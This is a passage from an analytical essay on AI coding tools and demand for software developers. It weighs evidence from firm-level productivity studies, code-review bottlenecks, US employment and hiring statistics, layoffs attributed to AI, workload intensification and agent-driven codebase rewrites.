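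The flat usage has two main possible explanations, and the data cannot distinguish between them. The new apps may be poor, because AI makes it easy to publish something that barely works, but someone still has to test it, polish it and adapt it to what people want. Or the apps may be as good as before but people haven't found them, because search rankings and recommendations can show only a limited number of products and users have limited time.

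These readings have different implications for the Jevons argument. If quality is the problem, developers still have valuable work to do in turning prototypes into good products, and demand for that work could grow. If attention is the problem, demand for consumer apps may be nearly saturated, and a new game mostly takes time from other games. If users are just slow to respond, the picture is more encouraging for the optimists, and apps from 2025 should gain users in their second year. Demirer and colleagues had barely a year of data from the coding-agent period, which is too short to check this.

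The marketplaces also exclude much of the software for which optimists expect the most latent demand. Companies' internal tools never appear in app stores, and neither does most software sold between businesses. Schieferdecker predicts programs made for a single person or a temporary need, but these would look like failures in the figures, because an app made for one family has fewer than ten ratings even if it serves them perfectly. The GitHub sample includes only people who were already active there, and it leaves out tools such as Replit and Lovable that are meant mainly for non-developers. Both halves of the study therefore miss the restaurant owners and teachers who Schmidt expects will make much of the new software.

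### Review inside companies

Chen and Stratton fill part of this gap with data on work inside companies. The data come from Jellyfish, whose software lets managers track their engineering teams' activity. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events recorded between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, meetings and AI tool use. It also includes records from Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks. Chen and Stratton count a task as finished when the team marks it as resolved, which happens once the code is in use.

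Their staggered difference-in-differences design relies on firms having adopted AI at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in January and a similar firm does so in July. Between January and June, the first firm's finished work grows by 10% and the second firm's by 6%. The difference of four percentage points is the estimated effect of the agents. They repeat this comparison across hundreds of firms and many dates.

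The result is valid only if the two firms would have grown similarly without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and trials, which has little to do with its growth. A firm that buys agents early because it expects a busy year would violate the assumption.

In an earlier post on the Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from the day it began using a business licence for one of two AI coding tools. Firm-level estimates therefore average over enthusiasts and engineers who hardly use the tools. This helps explain why these estimates are much smaller than those for individual adopters on GitHub.

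In the August version, assistants raised commits by 9%, a small but statistically significant increase. The estimated increases of 12% in lines of code and 5% in pull requests were not significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But neither tool produced a significant rise in resolved tasks or completed features. For agents, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%. Because bigger tasks could hide growth in a simple count, they also trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

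Three months later, the findings had changed. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a version of the paper dated 14 November, with data up to August 2026.

| After a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved tasks | no significant rise, at most 12% | +13.7%, borderline significance |

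The new estimate for finished work is just above the earlier upper limit of 12%. The sample of firms changed, so the two columns are not a clean comparison over time, but five more months of data with better agents probably account for some of the increase. The earlier limit applied only to the tools and firms of that period. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code.

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. In the August version, they found that after a firm adopts agents, reviews take longer and involve more comments, and reviewers send a larger share of changes back for revision. Woodruff reports November figures showing that the time from pull request to approval rose 56.1%. Code waits about 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself takes 58.5% longer, so reviewers are also putting more effort into each change, perhaps because the code arrives in a worse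 state.

Firms responded by shifting labour from coding, which fell by 22.7%, to review, which rose by 43.4%. Almost four-fifths of the firms had also adopted AI tools for review, but humans still did most of the reviewing. Hiring more reviewers would not quickly solve the problem, because in 82.8% of cases the reviewer already knew the part of the code under review, and a newcomer would have to learn it first.

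The extra review seems to have protected quality, since bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams were approving AI code with little scrutiny and that their products were breaking more often, but he withdrew both claims after reading this finding. He still cautioned that companies that pay to monitor their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports can miss serious failures in use.

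CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, found a similar pattern. According to O'Reilly, it analysed 28 million runs and found 59% more activity overall. But the median team's activity fell by 7% on the main branch, the shared version of a program from which teams usually make releases. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years.

The gap may have causes other than review. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version of the paper, suggested that teams spend some of the time they save on more testing or on tidying up old code. It also suggested that cautious companies give agents low-risk chores instead of new features for customers. A count of resolved tasks would leave out most of the value of this work.

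### How much cheaper is the finished product?

Neither study records prices, but the output figures give a rough idea of how far the cost of finished software could have fallen. If the same developers, working the same hours, publish 30% more releases, the labour per release falls by 23%. Bessen's basic model then shows how jobs would change at different elasticities.

| Measure of productivity | Gain | Fall in cost per unit | Jobs if elasticity is 0.5 | Jobs if elasticity is 2 |
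|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (Demirer and colleagues) | 180% | 64% | −40% | +180% |
| Releases (Demirer and colleagues) | 30% | 23% | −12% | +30% |
| Resolved tasks (Chen and Stratton, November) | 13.7% | 12% | −6% | +14% |

The figures for finished work suggest a much smaller boom or collapse than commit counts alone would. The bottleneck weakens the case for a boom, because a 12% cost reduction will persuade few restaurants to commission their first program, and the case for a collapse, because companies still need most of their developers to get products out. Real savings are probably smaller than the table suggests, because developers' wages are only part of the cost and companies also pay for the AI tools.

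Chen and Stratton counted each firm's total staff from LinkedIn profiles and its engineers from activity in Jellyfish. They found no significant change in either that they could attribute to AI. For AI agents, their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment and of more than 13.8% in engineering employment.

The margin for total employment is narrow enough to rule out mass layoffs across these firms by March 2026, but the margin for engineers is too wide to show whether demand is elastic. If demand is inelastic, the last row of the table predicts a 6% loss of engineering jobs, well within the 13.8% margin. If engineers made up 40% of a firm's staff, that loss would reduce total employment by about 2.5%, also within the margin for that figure. So the result does not show that demand has grown enough to prevent a modest loss of engineering jobs. It also covers only firms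 that adopted AI, and jobs could appear or disappear elsewhere, such as at competitors or at companies that have never had a developer.

Companies can partly choose what to do with the time they save. In an interview with Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommended smaller teams, which spend less time on coordination. A company could then retrain people or hire new ones for the later stages, or it could keep all its developers and run more teams on more projects. The last option fits the Jevons argument, but it works only if the company has enough other projects worth doing.

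Long-run data support the optimistic view more than these studies do. A Boston University research group calculates that total software output grew even faster than output per developer between 2003 and 2025 (TPRI, 2026), though most of that period came before coding agents.

### Newer tools

In a trial by the research organisation METR, with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer over their tasks when they could use AI. People still cite this result, although the tools it measured have long since been replaced and METR could not repeat the measurement. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that a second experiment, begun in August 2025, gave an unreliable signal. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the people who gained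 most were probably missing. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. The raw results suggested a speed-up of 18% for developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, with wide margins of error.

Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted agents during 2025 and followed their work until March 2026. The tools improved even within that period. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits was stable for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025.

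Later models are better still. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Opus 4.6 was itself a successor to Opus 4.5. But the task had one clear measure of success and needed no colleague's approval, so the pilot is evidence only about the stage of work that was already fastest.

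Evidence that later stages are speeding up comes mainly from AI companies. Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI merged into its public Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each one would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's merged work would have taken more than 24 hours. All of this work was accepted into the product, but the times are AI estimates, and few companies are as well placed to use coding agents as OpenAI, which makes Codex.

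METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. Better scores on well-defined tasks also don't show that more products are being finished and used by customers.

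Woodruff summarises two simulations of the next five years from Chen and Stratton's November version. If review stays at its present speed, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, however fast coding becomes. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Woodruff worries that managers who see the second figure will be tempted to approve code that nobody has understood, because reported approval times get shorter whether a company reviews faster or reviews less.

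## Has demand for software developers risen or fallen?

Chen and Stratton's company data were too imprecise to show whether AI had changed the number of engineering jobs. National statistics cover many more people but seem to contradict each other. *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reported in March that US developer employment had reached a record. In the same month, *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) found that growth in coding jobs had slowed sharply since ChatGPT's release. Job advertisements for developers began to recover in 2025, but American companies now hire fewer than half as many software engineers as in 2022.

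These findings are compatible. The number of developers has kept growing, but more slowly than before 2022. How much AI has contributed to the growth or the slowdown is still unclear.

### A record number of developers

According to Bessen, the US had 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Output per developer grew by 6.0% a year between 2022 and 2025, up from 3.9% a year between 2003 and 2022. Total software output, adjusted for price changes, grew by about 9.3% a year. Bessen reasons that companies needed more developers because output grew faster than productivity, and concludes that demand for software is still elastic enough for better tools to create jobs.

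However, Bessen calculates productivity by dividing output by the number of developers, so output growing faster than productivity just means that the number of developers grew. It doesn't explain why customers bought more software. They may have bought more because it became cheaper and better, as Bessen argues, but also because their own businesses were growing or because investors were paying for a wave of new AI products. Only the first reason would be evidence of elastic demand.

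The growth rates also don't match the headcount. If output grew by 9.3% a year and output per developer by 6.0%, the number of developers would have grown by about 3.1% a year (1.093 ÷ 1.06 = 1.031), or 9.6% over three years. Bessen's headcount implies about 2.1 million developers in late 2022, so the gain should have been about 200,000, half the gain he reports.

Most of the difference seems to come from the dates, because the productivity figures stop in 2025 and the headcount runs to February 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* reports an average of 2,085,000 employed developers in 2022, based on the government's monthly survey of households. The figures in the bureau's *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* work out to 2,254,000 for 2025. The gain of 169,000, or 8.1%, is close to what Bessen's growth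 rates imply. Reaching 2.5 million would have required roughly 250,000 more developers in February 2026 than the 2025 average.

Some of that jump may be real, but a figure for one occupation in one month depends on relatively few respondents, and statisticians update the survey's population estimates every January without recalculating earlier months. The yearly averages are more reliable than a single record month, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that 2025 is not strictly comparable with other years because a government shutdown stopped it from collecting data that October.

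It is also unclear whether the 9.3% covers the years since 2022 or the whole period since 2003. If it is the long-run average, the number of developers grew by about 4.9% a year over the whole period but by only 2.6% a year after 2022, going by the yearly averages. Output growth since 2022 would then have been about 8.8% a year, slightly below the long-run average, even though productivity was rising faster. This would fit the Jevons argument badly, because if demand is elastic, faster productivity growth should raise output growth by even more, other things being equal.

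### Slower growth after ChatGPT

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, studied this change in pace directly. They defined "coders" as people in occupations for which programming is an important skill, according to a Department of Labor rating. Besides developers and programmers, the group covers database administrators, mathematicians and physicists. It includes over five million people, or about 3.7% of American workers.

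The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1.0% a year afterwards. Many coders work in industries that boomed during the pandemic and then slumped, so Crane and Soto needed to separate changes specific to coders from changes across their industries. They estimated how many coders there would have been if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce.

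Suppose half of all coders work in software companies and half in banks. Over one year, the number of other employees grows by 2% in software companies and by 4% in banks. If nothing affects coders in particular, their number should grow by 3%, the average of the two. If it grows by only 1%, something specific to coding has held it back by two percentage points. Crane and Soto did this calculation month by month for all industries, weighting each by its share of coders.

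| Where coders work | Yearly growth before ChatGPT | Yearly growth after | Change in growth, in points | Change after the industry adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Industries with over 10% coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | −6.2 | −3.6 |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% | −2.0 | −3.0 |

The slump in coders' industries explains only a small part of the slowdown across the economy. It explains more in the industries that employ the most coders, where adjusting for it reduces the estimated slowdown from 6.2 points to 3.6.

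A shortfall of about 3% a year, starting from 5.7 million coders and lasting three years, comes to roughly 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto decline to interpret this as the number of jobs AI has eliminated. Total coder employment kept growing, and most of the people who would have filled the missing jobs probably found other work. Some may be in management jobs that now involve more coding.

The industry adjustment also makes a Jevons effect harder to detect. If cheaper code allowed a software company to expand, the company would hire more salespeople and managers as well as more coders. Crane and Soto's method would attribute that expansion to the industry and remove it from the estimate. The 3% therefore measures how far employers shifted away from coders, given the size of their industries. It would not show whether AI had made those industries larger or smaller.

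In Crane and Soto's own example, cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work but also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The number of tellers stayed about the same from 1980. Yet the method indicates a large loss, because tellers became a smaller part of a growing banking workforce.

For coders, no such expansion offset the shift. Employers' payroll records show that the industries with the most coders grew by 3.8% a year before the pandemic and by 4.7% a year from then until October 2022. After ChatGPT's release, they shrank by about 1% a year. Any boost from cheaper code was too small to keep them growing.

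Crane and Soto also repeated the calculation for the occupations least exposed to AI and found no clear slowdown in the main comparison, which makes a general economic cause less likely. However, when they made the group of coders about 25% larger or smaller, most estimates stayed negative but about half lost statistical significance. The gap between actual and expected coder employment widened mainly from the middle of 2024, a plausible date for an effect of AI. But a formal test for a change in trend dates the break to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released.

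### Who counts as a developer?

Bessen's figures and Crane and Soto's differ much less when programmers are counted along with developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* describes developers as people who design software and programmers as people who write the code. But Crane and Soto found from workers' descriptions of their duties that most developers also write code.

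The number of people working full time under the title "programmer" fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 422,000 in 2022 and 352,000 in 2025, according to the *Employed full time* series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT was released. At least part of the growth in developers is probably due to a change of job title.

The household survey shows how much this matters.

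| Employed Americans | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2,085,000 | 2,254,000 | +8.1% |
| Programmers | 457,000 | 381,000 | −16.6% |
| Developers and programmers | 2,542,000 | 2,635,000 | +3.7% |
| The same, plus testers, web developers and web designers | 2,793,000 | 2,842,000 | +1.8% |

The combined number of developers and programmers grew by 1.2% a year, almost the same rate as Crane and Soto's much broader group. But changes in job titles may hide some growth. Over the same three years, a catch-all category for other computer occupations grew by 22%, from 969,000 to 1,181,000. Some of those people could be doing work that developers used to do, under newer titles that don't fit the official list.

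A separate government survey, of employers instead of households, leaves out the self-employed. It counted 1,534,790 developers in May 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 1,687,890 in May 2025, according to WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, which compiles official data. This is a 10% increase, but each figure combines three years of survey responses, so the increase includes some of the hiring boom before ChatGPT.

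The two surveys' counts of developers differ by hundreds of thousands, but both show an increase. Comparing a starting figure from one survey with a final figure from the other could greatly misstate the change.

### Vacancies and hires

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, tracks job postings rather than employment. Between late February 2025 and June 2026, US postings for software developers rose by almost 15%, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Developer postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while total postings were back to about theirs.

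Both comparisons are correct. With postings in February 2020 set at 100, they were at about 63 when the recovery began and 72.5 in June 2026. The recovery had therefore reversed about a quarter of the decline.

Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, and many of those were also senior. This fits the bottleneck in code review, since companies with more code to check need people who can judge it. New graduates have benefited less, and the Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) describes a difficult market for them.

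More recent figures are weaker. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), a newsletter report from 10 November, uses data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Engineering openings grew by 29% during 2024 and by 15% during 2025, but by only 2.5% in the year before the report, and there were fewer in November than in March.

Indeed's figures differ partly because its US postings come from all kinds of employers, and about a fifth of American developers work in finance, insurance or manufacturing. The recovery may have ended in the spring, or it may have continued at banks and manufacturers while technology companies slowed. Indeed's study ends in June, too early to show which happened.

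Rachitsky also reports actual hires, using another company's data on the careers of 124 million professionals. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, down from a peak of 239,000 in 2022. The number has fallen every year since 2022.

Employment can reach a record even when hiring falls this much, because it depends on departures as well as hires. If a company with 1,000 engineers loses 200 in a year and hires 240, it grows by 40. If it loses 80 the next year and hires 100, it still grows by 20, even though hiring has fallen by more than half.

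The annual number of hires is a poor measure of how many engineers have work, because many hires are engineers moving from one company to another, which doesn't change the national total. In a weak market, people hold on to their jobs, so fewer positions become vacant and companies make fewer hires. The number of hires is therefore more useful as a guide to how easily an engineer can find a new job.

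Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen by 44% while hires have fallen by 17%, and the reason is unclear. Rachitsky infers that companies are finding it harder to recruit great engineers. That may be right, but his data on openings are global and his data on hires cover only the US, so companies could also be recruiting more abroad. They may also have become more selective, or be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill. Rachitsky sees a hopeful sign in the record number of openings for technology recruiters, nearly four times as many as in mid-2023. Companies don't usually look for recruiters unless they intend to hire.

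### Other causes of the slump and the recovery

*Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026) points out that software job postings peaked before ChatGPT was released, and Indeed Hiring Lab notes that vacancies in AI-exposed occupations also began falling before then. ChatGPT therefore can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

Interest rates also began to rise in March 2022, which made borrowing more expensive for companies and gave investors less reason to wait years for a profit. As the pandemic eased, people spent less of their money online, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta. Cryptocurrency prices fell too, which hurt that industry's companies, another employer of programmers. Many companies had hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022, assuming the boom would last.

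Crane and Soto tested whether the industries with the most coders had simply hired too early. They compared growth before the pandemic with growth from 2020 to July 2025 across dozens of industries. Those with the most coders grew almost exactly as much as their earlier growth would have predicted, so several years of flat employment could be just a return to trend. That explanation would become less plausible if employment stayed flat for several more years.

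A change in tax law might explain why coders lost ground to their colleagues within the same industries, which overhiring by whole industries doesn't. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for research spending over five years instead of taking it at once. Developers' salaries usually count as research spending, so the change made developers in particular more expensive, and adjusting for industry would not remove that effect. Crane and Soto doubt that the tax change explains the whole slowdown, because the slowdown also appears in industries with few coders, where the change should matter less. Studies disagree about how the law affected research spending.

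The cause of the recovery is just as hard to establish. Indeed Hiring Lab measures the recovery from the launch of Claude Code and calls the timing "a coincidence that cannot be ignored", while accepting that correlation does not prove causation. It also found that the occupations most exposed to AI had the largest recovery in postings between May 2025 and May 2026. But postings for these occupations had generally fallen the furthest since 2022, so they had more room to recover with or without AI.

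Even if AI did cause the recovery, cheaper code need not be the reason. Companies that build AI products would need developers even if coding tools had never improved. Crane and Soto estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had fewer than 15,000 employees, many of them not coders. Multiplying that by six to include start-ups and AI teams at other companies still gives less than 2% of American coders. So the AI industry is too small to explain the level of employment, but it could account for a good part of the modest rise in vacancies, especially since over a third of that rise is in jobs with AI in the title.

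Chen and Stratton compared earlier and later adopters to isolate the effect of AI. National figures can't isolate it because every employer went through the events of 2022 at the same time.

### Layoffs that companies blamed on AI

Executives sometimes name AI as the reason for layoffs, but this may be an unreliable sign of falling demand for developers. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examined several prominent cases and concluded that companies were using AI as an excuse, a practice known as "AI washing".

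Block, the payments company behind Cash App, announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI models had improved in late 2025 and made smaller, flatter teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist at Cash App wrote that employees had seen very limited productivity gains from AI.

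Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April. Evan Spiegel, its chief executive, gave AI as the main reason and said it now generated 65% of the company's new code. An activist investor had just been campaigning for lower costs, and Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. The cuts included 150 jobs of various kinds in the augmented reality division. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI had been the cause, Snap would have cut programmers and other workers exposed to AI across the company.

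Intuit, which makes accounting software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, and news reports connected the two. Its chief executive denied that AI had anything to do with the cuts. He said they were aimed at excess layers of management and jobs that mainly involved coordination.

These cases show that AI was not the whole explanation, but they don't rule it out as a contributing cause. A company that has to save money may choose to cut the jobs it thinks AI can do. A chief executive also has reasons to deny that AI played a role, such as protecting the morale of the remaining staff.

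To collect this information systematically, New York State added a checkbox for AI in March 2025 to the notices that companies must file before mass layoffs. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so. It laid off 46 people, out of about 25,000 in all the layoffs on file.

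The filings are strong evidence that few companies are willing to tell a regulator that AI replaced their workers, but weaker evidence that it didn't. Companies decide for themselves what counts as an AI layoff and gain nothing by reporting one. The filings also cover every occupation, not just software, and don't count jobs that companies decide not to fill.

Companies may be cutting staff more because of what they expect from AI than because of what it has already done. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of over 1,000 executives, published in the *Harvard Business Review*, in which 21% said they had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI and another 39% had made smaller ones. Only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they had put to use. In a different survey, 59% of US hiring managers admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it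 sounds better than financial trouble.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat job cuts made in anticipation of AI as further evidence that executives believe misleading stories. But AI was still part of the reason people lost their jobs, whether or not the executives were right about it. Crane and Soto describe how expectations about AI could also slow employment growth without layoffs. Hiring and firing are expensive, so a company that expects to need fewer coders soon may stop recruiting now, before productivity has improved. Such a slowdown would be weak evidence about the elasticity of demand for software, and companies might reverse it if the expected gains didn't materialize.

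Narayanan and Kapoor also cite research that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring, because companies that lay off experienced people have to pay severance and lose the knowledge they need to use AI well. If that is right, the absence of AI layoffs is not very reassuring, and the low number of hires since 2022 deserves more attention.

### Pay and the official forecast

Software developers' median salary rose 6.9%, from $127,260 in May 2022 to $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Consumer prices rose more than that, whereas a shortage of developers should have made their pay rise quickly. In *The data does not show mass unemployment*, Lemire (2026) gives an average salary of about $148,000, slightly higher than before, and notes that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. Crane and Soto found no sudden change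 in coders' wages around 2022.

These averages can hide a change in who has the jobs. When companies hire more senior people and fewer beginners, average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise. The unemployment rate for developers was 3.3% in 2025, below the 4.3% for all workers but above the 2.5% for managers and professionals as a whole. These rates suggest that demand for developers has not collapsed, but that there is no shortage of them either.

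In its latest forecast, published on 27 August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developer jobs to grow 10%, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035. It cites demand for software for AI, robots and connected devices, and for protection against cyberattacks. The bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.5% for all occupations. WageDex lists a decline of 7.3% for programmers.

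The forecast for developers is still much lower than the one it replaced. As recently as July, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) projected an increase of 15.8%, or 267,700 jobs, between 2024 and 2034. The new figure is 174,700, about a third less. That is roughly 17,500 additional jobs a year, compared with an average gain of 51,000 a year in the employer survey between May 2022 and May 2025.

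## What happens to the workload of teams that adopt AI?

Forecasts of job numbers leave out how much work each person does. When AI saves a developer ten hours a week, the company can assign more projects, ask for more testing, shorten the week or eventually employ fewer people. Without new hiring, total developer hours rise only if the added tasks take more than the ten hours saved.

Studies of individual teams find a lot of extra output, including work that nobody would have done before. They also find signs of longer workdays, but few measure hours well.

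### Work that nobody would have done

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 records of its staff's Claude Code sessions. On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain.

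They also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Much of it was modest, such as building nice-to-have dashboards, writing tedious tests and documentation, and exploring ideas that would have taken too much work to try by hand. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to the same problem. Staff also fixed "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly structured code that people rarely prioritize. These fixes made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks.

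This is latent demand inside a company, and the survey can be used to estimate its size. Suppose a team used to finish 100 units of work and now finishes 150. If Claude contributes to 59% of the total, or about 89 units, and 27% of those would not have been done otherwise, that is 24 units, or about half of the additional 50. The team would have reached the rest later, or the company would have needed more people for it. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a percentage of someone's work is the same as a percentage of their output.

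The 27% is imprecise. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people to choose a band, the lowest being 0–20%. If that band counts as 10%, a group that did no new work would still average 10%. Respondents also had to guess what their colleagues would have done without Claude.

The survey was not anonymous, and employees were rating their own employer's product. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to take part, and only 31% of the people the researchers directly contacted replied. Anthropic's records do support a large increase in activity, since merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code. But pull requests grew much faster than releases among the GitHub developers Demirer and colleagues studied.

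For most kinds of task, respondents reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some spent much longer, either cleaning up Claude's code or continuing with problems they would once have abandoned. Anthropic could not tell whether people used the time they saved to do more engineering, supervise Claude or finish work earlier, so the study does not show whether total hours rose or fell.

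Most of the new work still needed people at the time. More than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. But between February and August 2025, the average session's longest run of Claude actions without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2, while human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. If that trend continues, each new project will add fewer human hours than a similar one did the year before.

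### Wider tasks and longer days

*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026), published in the *Harvard Business Review*, reports on an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. The two University of California, Berkeley researchers observed staff on site two days a week from April to December 2025. According to Isarta’s *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they also held about forty interviews with people in engineering, product, design and other departments.

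The company did not require anyone to use AI. Even so, employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so", according to a passage quoted in disassociated's *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken* (2026).

Because starting a task had become easy, staff prompted AI at lunch, during breaks and in meetings, and some found their breaks less refreshing as a result. They also kept several tasks going at once. Willison (2026) quotes a description of people who wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, ran several agents in parallel, or revived tasks they had long put off. He recognised the pattern from his own work and called the productivity boost exhausting.

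Some of the additional work fell on other people, such as engineers who helped colleagues with unfinished AI-written programs. AI can therefore save one employee an hour but take up part of another employee's hour, and a survey of only the first employee will overstate the time saved.

The revived tasks resemble the neglected work at Anthropic, which makes both findings more credible. But Ranganathan and Ye studied a single company without a comparison group, and it may have been heading for a busy year anyway. Seeing people work through lunch on twice-weekly visits didn't let them measure everyone's total hours. They describe the research as still in progress, and warn that early enthusiasm could give way to fatigue, worse work and resignations, in which case some of the increase would be temporary.

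Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports figures from Multitudes, a New Zealand company that helps businesses track their engineering work. In its data on more than 500 developers, merged pull requests rose by 27.2% and commits outside normal working hours by 19.6%. Lauren Peate, its chief executive, said people in interviews felt pressure to get more done, which seemed to lead them to work longer. The article does not establish that AI caused either change.

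The 19.6% rise in commits outside working hours is weaker evidence of longer hours than it looks, because commits measure output rather than time. Suppose a developer has always worked for an hour after dinner. If AI speeds up all of their work by 27%, their evening commits also rise by 27% in the same hour. At Multitudes' clients, out-of-hours commits rose by less than merged pull requests. If total commits grew as fast as pull requests did, the share made outside working hours fell by about 6%. The evidence for longer days therefore comes mostly from the interviews.

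The interviews also suggest a different reason for the extra hours, since Multitudes' developers felt that their employers expected more, while Ranganathan and Ye saw people take on more by choice. Scientific American notes that companies have often introduced AI after years of layoffs and expected the remaining staff to do more work with fewer resources. At such a company, each person may work longer even though total hours have fallen, and the layoffs may be as much a cause as the AI.

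### Better software or more repairs?

A team can also use the saved time to improve its software. *Scientific American* reports that in a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by Google's DORA research team, more than 80% said AI had made them more productive. But developers who used more AI were also more likely to have to undo or patch changes after release. These repairs add hours and pull requests without giving customers anything new.

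The companies that Chen and Stratton studied, by contrast, had no significant rise in bug reports, perhaps because they put much more work into review. A company that checks less before release may have to do more repairs afterwards.

Open-source developers seem to have made a different choice. A 2025 Harvard Business School working paper, which *Scientific American* also describes, found that AI could lead them to spend more time writing code and less on reviewing contributions and organising lists of problems to fix. Perhaps this is because many of them can choose their own tasks, while a company with paying customers needs someone to check its code.

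### Two rewrites that became worth doing

Rewriting a working program in a different programming language has long had a bad reputation because it can take a team a year or more, and users may notice no difference. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI agents have changed this because the old program serves as a detailed specification for the new one. Two examples from 2026 have unusually full accounts of their cost.

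Bun runs and packages JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, automatically prevents many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated the whole program to Rust in May.

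GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. This software keeps track of sessions and connects the agent to tools and AI models. The team wanted to build it into other programs, which was difficult with the original language, TypeScript. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led the move to Rust.

| | Bun | GitHub Copilot's agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig became about 780,000 lines of Rust | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
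| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| People | One engineer supervising up to 64 agents | One lead engineer, for about three weeks of his time, plus teammates |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 at public prices | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

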